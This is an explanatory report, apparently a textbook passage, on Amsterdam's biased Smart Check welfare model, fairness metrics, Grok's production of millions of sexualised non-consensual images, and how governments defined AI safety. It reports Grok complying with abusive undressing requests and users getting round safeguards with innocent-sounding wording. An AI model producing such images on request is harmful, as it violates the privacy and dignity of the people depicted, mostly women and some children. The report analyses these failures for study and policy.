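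The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It also hoped to protect applicants from debt, because people who are overpaid have to return the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, not catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

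Amsterdam officials knew from the national childcare benefits scandal how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for benefits fraud, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Fifteen features and 3,400 old cases

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic background.

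They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. This makes a decision easier to question but does not reveal every proxy. A caseworker could see that having several addresses had raised someone's score without knowing whether migrants tend to have more addresses than other applicants.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The past cases were also unusual because more than half of them had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice.

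Smart Check could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee would first check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision. The first check could spare some people a needless investigation, but having a person make the final decision could not undo the stress and delay an investigation had already caused.

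### Testing for bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and counted a flag as wrong if they saw no need to investigate. The test therefore measured the model against human judgement, which could itself be biased.

The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city checked its caseworkers for bias too. They had made the opposite errors, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

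Such results depend on how the tester measures fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
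| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not give every applicant who needs no investigation the same risk of being flagged. Suppose the model wrongly flags 140 people in each of two groups of 1,000. If 800 people in one group and 900 in the other needed no investigation, their risks of being wrongly flagged are 17.5% and 15.6%.

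### Reweighting the old cases

To correct the bias, the developers made some past cases count more than others during training, a technique called reweighting. They gave more weight to cases of Western applicants that had warranted investigation and cases of non-Western applicants that had not, and less to all others.

Suppose there are 100 old cases from each group, and 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones are labelled "investigation-worthy". If each labelled non-Western case counts as 5/6 of a case and each labelled Western one as 5/4, both totals become 50. The model is then less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

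In tests, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction dealt only with nationality, and the model still disadvantaged men. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model's existing bias against full-time parents, measured by the false positive rate, also grew substantially. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

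Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination is difficult because the groups soon become too small for reliable comparisons.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Better engineering could have fixed some of these problems, but some fairness measures conflict for mathematical reasons. The conflict involves four quantities, which a tester can calculate for each group:

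- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group whose applications really warrant investigation.
- Precision, or PPV (positive predictive value), is the share of flags that are correct.
- The miss rate, or FNR (false negative rate), is the share of applications warranting investigation that the model fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people needing no investigation whom the model flags anyway.

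In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who needed no investigation gives:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a model has the same precision and miss rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them have to differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 20% and 10%. In both, half of the model's flags are correct and it misses 30% of the cases it should find.

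| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that warrant investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 140 | 70 |
| Wrong flags | 140 | 70 |
| People who needed no investigation | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 7.8% |

A blameless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the model is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of cases in each. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 7.8%, but only by changing the model's precision or miss rate for that group. If the miss rate stayed the same, 69% of flags in group A would have to be correct, which would make a flag more reliable in group A than in group B. If the precision stayed the same, the model would have to miss 69% of the cases in group A that warrant investigation.

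*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended.

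Risk scores have a similar problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that a given score means the same probability in every group. The second is that people who turn out to have the predicted characteristic have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who turn out not to have it do too. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so Amsterdam could not avoid the conflict by returning to caseworkers.

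A more accurate model can reduce the differences between groups in both false positive rates and precision, though it cannot remove them all while it still makes mistakes. So neither result means that reducing one kind of unfairness must always increase another, although Lighthouse Reports comes close to claiming this when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. The mathematics also takes the base rates as given. In Amsterdam, these rates came from the judgements of city staff, so a difference between groups could reflect biased judgements as well as real differences in applications.

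### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model, in tests | Corrected model, in tests | Corrected model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Gender | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |
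| Parenthood | Not checked | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more than before | Applicants with children |

The model also failed to improve on caseworkers. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were about as likely to be correct as the caseworkers' flags. The sources disagree about whether the model and the caseworkers screened the same applications. In the Pulitzer Center version, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the model with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applications, which is weaker evidence than a side-by-side comparison.

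The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low. The model was trained on cases where more than half of the people warranted investigation, so it overestimated how common such cases were among new applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, a difference of 22%. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women equally.

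The city still could not show that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve it but accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

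The cancellation returned the work to caseworkers, whose errors had also affected women and Dutch applicants more often, so it may have done little for either group. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the city for treating the return to caseworkers as if it were not a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The best argument for having tried a model is that its bias is easier to measure than that of many caseworkers working separately.

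### An objection to the purpose

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed even a fairer version of Smart Check. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Staff reduced the number of features and removed age in response to the council's comments, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

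The formula above helps explain why a low base rate matters. Suppose a model looks only for fraud, finds 70% of it and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, fewer than one flag in five will be correct. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so these figures don't describe its performance, but any model that searches for something rare has the same difficulty.

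De Koning thought that fear of another scandal had made the council too emotional to ever approve the project. That may be true of some members, but it does not answer the council's argument about proportionality. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city's guide, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that it rejected the project. The council could influence how the model worked but not whether the city built it. Elected city councillors had little more say, since they only heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start.

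Officials cannot easily guess what benefit recipients would accept. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, who chose between slower decisions by humans and faster ones by AI with more wrongful rejections. Recipients were more sceptical of the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in it even when paid to guess accurately. These were hypothetical choices in other countries, but they are a good reason to ask the people affected directly, and early enough that a refusal could still change the plan.

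Equal error rates would not have answered the council's objection. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether detaining people for crimes they might commit would be just if the predictions showed no racial disparity. One could still object that the state owes every defendant better treatment. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a related conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* explains that a fairness measure can show how large a difference is but not whether it is justified.

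De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a wrong flag would probably lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

### What other checks would have missed

The known faults entered during data collection, through subjective labels and unrepresentative cases, and when the developers set the threshold. If the Participation Council was right, the main fault was in the model's purpose and existed before the city collected any data. Bias appeared first in testing and then, in a different form, in live use. It harmed applicants who faced suspicion or an investigation without good reason. This was an ethics failure, but not a safety failure in the engineering sense unless an investigation caused serious psychological injury or a similar harm.

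Robustness tests often check whether small or unusual changes to the input disrupt a model's output. Smart Check could have given almost the same score when an applicant's savings changed by a few euros, and so passed such a test, while still wrongly flagging women more often than men. A test with a realistic mix of applications might have revealed the low threshold, but it would have missed the bias unless the testers compared results between groups.

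Access controls would also have missed the unfair outcome. The city carried out a security check, the BIO Quickscan, and a privacy risk assessment. Such precautions can stop an outsider from stealing applicants' financial details or changing the model. In Smart Check, however, authorised staff used genuine records for the purpose the city had approved.

The city's own bias tests found the first problem, and the pilot found the second before the model came into general use. A longer trial, run on current applications alongside caseworkers but with no effect on applicants, might have found both. It would have needed enough wrongly flagged applications to distinguish bias from chance, and it would have had to check the results for parents and for combinations of groups.

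The case resembles safety failures in that good test results did not carry over to live use, as with OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o. Smart Check's training cases were also a poor match for the applications it would screen, as pictures of clear roads would be for a car that has to drive in fog. But everyone agrees that the car should brake in time, so its engineers know what a successful fix would look like. In Amsterdam, people disagreed about which errors mattered most and whether the city should use a model for this purpose at all.

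## Privacy, safety and abuse in one incident: Grok's sexualised images

Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people by producing what its users asked for, whereas Amsterdam's model had harmed people through its mistakes. In nine days Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures on X, the social network in the same corporate group. Many were altered photographs of real women who had not consented, and some showed children. Authorities have since investigated whether the pictures were illegal content, misused personal data or involved crimes, and whether the platform failed to manage its risks.

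### How the feature reached the public

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the product changes that preceded the incident. Grok could first generate images in August 2024. In March 2025 xAI gave the same ability to @Grok, an account on X that answers users who mention it, and about a month later @Grok could also edit pictures. Grok Imagine, a new model introduced in July, was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's.

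Each step made the product more useful, but together they let a stranger alter someone's photograph, keep the face recognisable and publish the result. Pictures made on Grok's own app and website stayed private unless the user shared a link, while @Grok posted its pictures in public threads. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 95% of the messages to @Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts.

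Requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to AI Forensics. On 28 December @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, and the companies say they began investigating that day. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. The editing button already existed for most of the earlier period, so it cannot explain the fourteenfold increase by itself, and the publicity probably mattered a great deal.

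### Counting the images

To estimate how many of the pictures were sexualised, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. The journalists also checked a selection by hand. They put the total at 1.8 million sexualised images of women, at least 41% of everything @Grok posted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse, instead drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, and the Center scaled this up to about 4.6 million images:

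estimated total = (12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The same method gives an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in the sample. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. The sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 1%.

The definition matters much more, because the Center counted pictures of men as well as women and treated swimwear and underwear as sexual. Someone who edited their own beach photograph could therefore have added to the total. Nobody knows how many of the sexualised images were made without consent. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, overstates the estimate by describing all 3 million as non-consensual.

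For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics sampled 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the share the Center found for children. But these people were not necessarily in minimal clothing, and Google's Gemini model judged their ages from the pictures.

The companies' own figures are of little help. X told the Canadian investigators that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but that count covered only posts that users in Canada had reported. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such material on Grok's app and website.

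### Ten days, then a paywall

On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all afterwards. The paywall alone could therefore have cut the number of images by nearly four-fifths without changing what the remaining users could make. The other measures seem to have had some effect too, because the share of images with people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January.

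Accounts differ on whether the fix covered the rest of Grok. The company told the Canadian investigators that it applied the same block to the app and website on 14 January. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still let users make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform. (A deepfake here is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person.) The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't date those tests, so they may predate the latest safeguards.

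X says its measures roughly halved the violations. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved, and it criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce technical blocks. From 31 December to 8 January, @Grok posted an average of about 490,000 images a day. If the two estimates are roughly right, between 200,000 and 320,000 of each day's images were sexualised, so each day of delay allowed many more to be posted.

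### The same pictures under different laws

Online-safety law deals with the spread of illegal content. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is examining whether X properly assessed that risk, took proportionate steps to keep illegal images from users and removed them quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that it stopped examining children's access to pornography in October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover some chatbots. Ofcom may therefore have no power over an image made privately in xAI's app, even though it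 would if @Grok posted the same image on X.

Data-protection law governs the use of a person's information, so it applies even before anyone publishes anything. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) is investigating X and xAI, including whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok's design. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead regulator for X under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is asking whether X had a lawful basis for using the data and assessed the impact beforehand.

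The European Commission is examining whether X anticipated the risks of Grok. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms have to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The reports did discuss generative AI in general, according to AI Forensics. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which built-in services to leave out of their risk reports.

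Criminal law deals with what particular people did. French authorities began investigating the deepfakes in early January, and *Elon Musk's xAI chatbot Grok faces ICO probe* reports that prosecutors raided X's Paris offices on 3 February. In the UK, creating or requesting such images became unlawful on 6 February, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). The change came too late to cover most of the requests in this case, but sharing intimate images without consent was already an offence.

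| Authority | Opened | Latest known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Open, with no provisional finding |
| ICO | 3 February | No published outcome known |
| Data Protection Commission | 16 February | No published outcome known |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found violations on 11 June; matter not resolved |
| European Commission | January | Undecided |
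| French prosecutors | January | Raid in February; no later outcome known |

Canada's privacy commissioner cannot issue orders or fines, according to the news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The companies rejected the findings and refused to suspend Grok Imagine, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits.

Victims have also gone to court. The British MP Jess Asato wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. Since May 2026, platforms in the US have had to remove non-consensual deepfakes within 48 hours of a report. In *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, Indicator doubted that this rule would cover bikini pictures and noted that victims have to find and report the images. An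 EU ban that took effect in the first week of December instead targets AI "nudification" tools themselves.

### A privacy harm without a leak

An attacker could have used Copilot to steal confidential information, but Grok's users didn't need to steal anything. The original photograph was often public, and Grok fabricated the harmful part of the new image.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual, and includes pictures that appear to be about someone even if they are inaccurate. It adds that people who post a holiday photograph do not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexualised one. This fits the idea of privacy as control over one's data, which people can lose even if no secret is revealed. One might argue that a false picture is closer to defamation because it reveals nothing private. Such a picture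 can also lead to someone losing a job or being blackmailed, whether or not viewers know it is fake.

The two kinds of harm need different protection. Encryption and access controls protect stored data from thieves, but they don't stop an authorised user from altering a public photograph. People also couldn't protect themselves by staying off X, because a user could alter a picture posted by their friend or employer.

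The companies argued that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that the pictures served personal and artistic purposes. Users are responsible for their requests, but xAI processed those requests on a service it controlled and could have refused them. The maker of an ordinary photo editor never sees what its customers do with it. The Canadian office also noted that the companies collected the photographs and prompts as part of a commercial service. It accepted that checking the consent of everyone depicted might be impractical, so it concluded that the companies needed safeguards to prevent such images altogether.

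### Neither an accident nor an attack

Deliberately asking Grok for a sexualised image of someone is misuse, not an accident. The target was the person in the photograph and usually not the system, because Grok's data stayed confidential, its weights were intact and the service kept running. Some researchers place misuse under safety and others under security.

The companies told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, which would make the incident closer to an attack. AI Forensics says that simple, direct requests worked, so nobody needed to evade the safeguards. Both accounts may be true of different users or days, but about half the images in AI Forensics' unfiltered sample showed people in minimal clothing, which is hard to attribute to a few users skilled at evasion.

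The distinction affects which precautions a company takes. In its privacy assessment, xAI foresaw that someone might use Grok to make sexual images for exploitation or blackmail. One of its precautions was to limit queries from people who had not logged in, so that it could trace abusers to an account and ban it. That might deter a lone criminal who wants to stay hidden, but it did little against a crowd making requests in public from their own accounts, a possibility xAI had not considered.

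The assessment also left out @Grok, on the grounds that the account involved no new processing of data. That was true, but the main change was that the account published images automatically. X had assessed an earlier image model but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after its release.

AI Forensics calls the episode "foreseeable misuse", an idea from product safety. A ladder maker, for example, has to expect people to stand on the top step despite a warning label. Samra, a lawyer writing about the Canadian findings, reads them as a warning that AI developers may be held responsible for such misuse.

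### Why the victims' sex matters

In the sample collected by AI Forensics, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, and 83% of those making requests appeared to be men. These figures rely on appearances, but a few misjudgements could not explain so large an imbalance. The gender imbalance between the people harmed and the people making requests makes this a case of ethics as well as safety.

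The fairness measures used in Amsterdam might not detect this inequality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok receives 10,000 abusive requests, 8,100 about women and 1,900 about men, and complies with 90% of each. The compliance rates are equal, but Grok produces 7,290 images of women and 1,710 of men. The inequality comes from the requests, and making more images of men would not be an acceptable way to correct it. Reducing compliance for all requests would help women most, because most of the requests are about them.

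A safeguard can still be unfair in what it covers. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A filter that detects only nudity would allow the edit, although the woman may experience it as a serious violation.

### Where xAI could have prevented it

xAI introduced the fault during design, by combining editing of strangers' photographs with automatic publication, and did not catch it in testing. The fault became apparent in operation, as users more often asked Grok to undress people. Most of the people responsible were misusing a working system, and they harmed the people depicted, mainly women but also children. If any of the people depicted suffered severe psychological injury, the case was also a safety failure in the engineering sense. Vergnolle also mentions accusations that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material. If a court upheld them,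 part of the fault would lie in data collection.

A design rule that let @Grok edit only pictures the requester had posted would probably have prevented the most abuse, because users could not have altered a stranger's photograph simply by replying to it. They could still have copied the photograph and posted it themselves, so the rule would have needed a second safeguard.

The best candidate is a check on the finished picture before publication. The company already had keyword filters, which miss requests in harmless-sounding language, and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which cannot match a newly generated picture. A model that examines the output avoids both problems. Journalists at The New York Times used two such models to sort half a million of these pictures, so the technology was available. The check would have blocked some innocent beach photographs and missed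 some abuse.

Before release, testers could have typed the plain requests that users later made. This would not have taken many people, though Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could also have switched off @Grok's image tools on 28 December, when it began investigating. That would have blocked some legitimate editing, but the 4.4 million images counted from 31 December onwards would not have appeared while the tools were off.

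## Where governments have drawn the boundary

The authorities investigating Grok each work under a law that determines which harms count. Governments have also set up institutes and written frameworks for "AI safety" in general, and had to decide what the term covers. In 2023 the British government included both biased answers and the loss of human control under the term. In June 2026 the US government used a narrower test, selecting advanced models for early inspection based on how well they can attack computer systems.

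### Bletchley Park and the first institute

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists safety as a separate item alongside human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues that governments needed to address, and calls all of them "critically important".

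The declaration then turned to "particular safety risks" from the most capable models, which might come from deliberate misuse or difficulty controlling a model. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the joint agenda at the end covered only these frontier risks. Both sides of the later argument can cite the text, because the countries treated bias as an urgent problem but did not clearly call it a safety problem.

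British officials counted bias and discrimination as part of AI safety. When a UK Parliament committee asked about them, Matt Clifford, who helped organise the AI Safety Summit, said "we very much see them as dimensions of safety". In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

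The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the institute's first remit, which had four areas for testing: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, the strength of a system's safeguards, loss of control, and societal impacts. Societal impacts included biased output, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and psychological effects. The institute planned to study some of these after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems. Under this remit, it could have examined both GPT-4o's flattery and the privacy harm done with Grok. It had no power over releases and did not intend to certify any system as safe.

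### Safety becomes security in London

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

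Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. Kyle's department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination.

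Most of the risks in the letter are forms of misuse, not attacks on AI systems, so "security" here does not have its engineering sense. Kyle also kept loss of control, a risk that needs no human adversary. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". The speech contradicts Meyer (2025), who wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on this danger.

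The claim that nothing had changed is harder to accept. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said much the same. Security had been the larger part of the work, since three of the four original testing areas fit the new name. But the AI Safety Institute had also taken steps on the fourth, societal impacts. Its third progress report announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead that research, and Meyer adds that the institute had invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in systems used by transport and emergency services. The government seems to have kept most of the work and withdrawn a public commitment to the rest. It is unclear how much research on bias stopped, because Kyle's wording ranged from "will not focus on"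 to the looser "doesn't centre on".

Critics objected to the withdrawal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He thought it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with these harms, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

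Birtwistle's examples are weaker than the rest of the argument. The institute had always concentrated on the most advanced AI, so it would probably not have examined a welfare algorithm like Amsterdam's under either name. The greater loss concerns general-purpose models, which other organisations build into many services. The institute had begun testing these models before release, when few other outsiders can, and a grant programme for fairness projects does not replace that testing.

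Kyle mainly argued that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Amsterdam's experience somewhat supports this, because choosing between conflicting measures of fairness was partly a political decision. Scientists can still measure how a model's answers differ between groups and let others judge which differences are unjust. They already do something similar with weapons, measuring how much a model helps a novice without deciding how much help is acceptable.

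The subjects may also be hard to separate in practice. Chris Sestito, the head of the security company HiddenLayer, warned in the Axios article *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against sorting problems too rigidly into categories such as bias and harmful content. For example, a specialist might class work on preventing AI-made images of child sexual abuse as safety, security or ethics. That work continued after the renaming.

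The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That wording is broad enough to include bias again, but it does not reverse the 2025 decision.

### Washington drops the word

The US renamed its AI Safety Institute less than four months after the UK renamed its own. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited in this way.

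He kept national security as a reason for testing. CAISI would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. Its other tasks were commercial or diplomatic, including assessing international competition and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

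The announcement mentioned neither bias nor loss of control. Loss of control does not fit easily under the word "demonstrable", because nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control before it happens. Testers can, however, look for warning signs, such as a model deceiving its operators.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Each describes part of the announcement, since the government kept its testing of dangerous capabilities, but the testing body now also had to promote the industry it tested.

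### A narrower international report

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has also become narrower, though in a different way. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they limited the report, after extensive consultation, to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which separated frontier risks from wider effects on fairness and privacy.

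The report uses "emerging" to include risks that it says are already causing documented harm, and it does not limit the term to risks relevant to national security. It still has chapters on jobs and on human autonomy, neither of which appeared in Kyle's letter or Lutnick's announcement. It also covers non-consensual intimate images, so the abuse carried out with Grok remains within its scope. Both editions deal only with general-purpose AI, so they would not have covered Amsterdam's model.

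Leaving bias and privacy largely to others is sensible, provided that someone does cover them. A separate report could go into more depth than a few pages in a very long document. But a government that asks its advisers only about the *International AI Safety Report* will now hear little about either subject, and may not notice the change because the title is the same.

### Four compulsory risks in Europe

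The EU started from a law instead of an institute. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs accepts the code's commitments. Under the Safety and Security chapter, developers of these models must always assess four risks:

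- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model helps somebody cause an attack or an accident.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model makes large and sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
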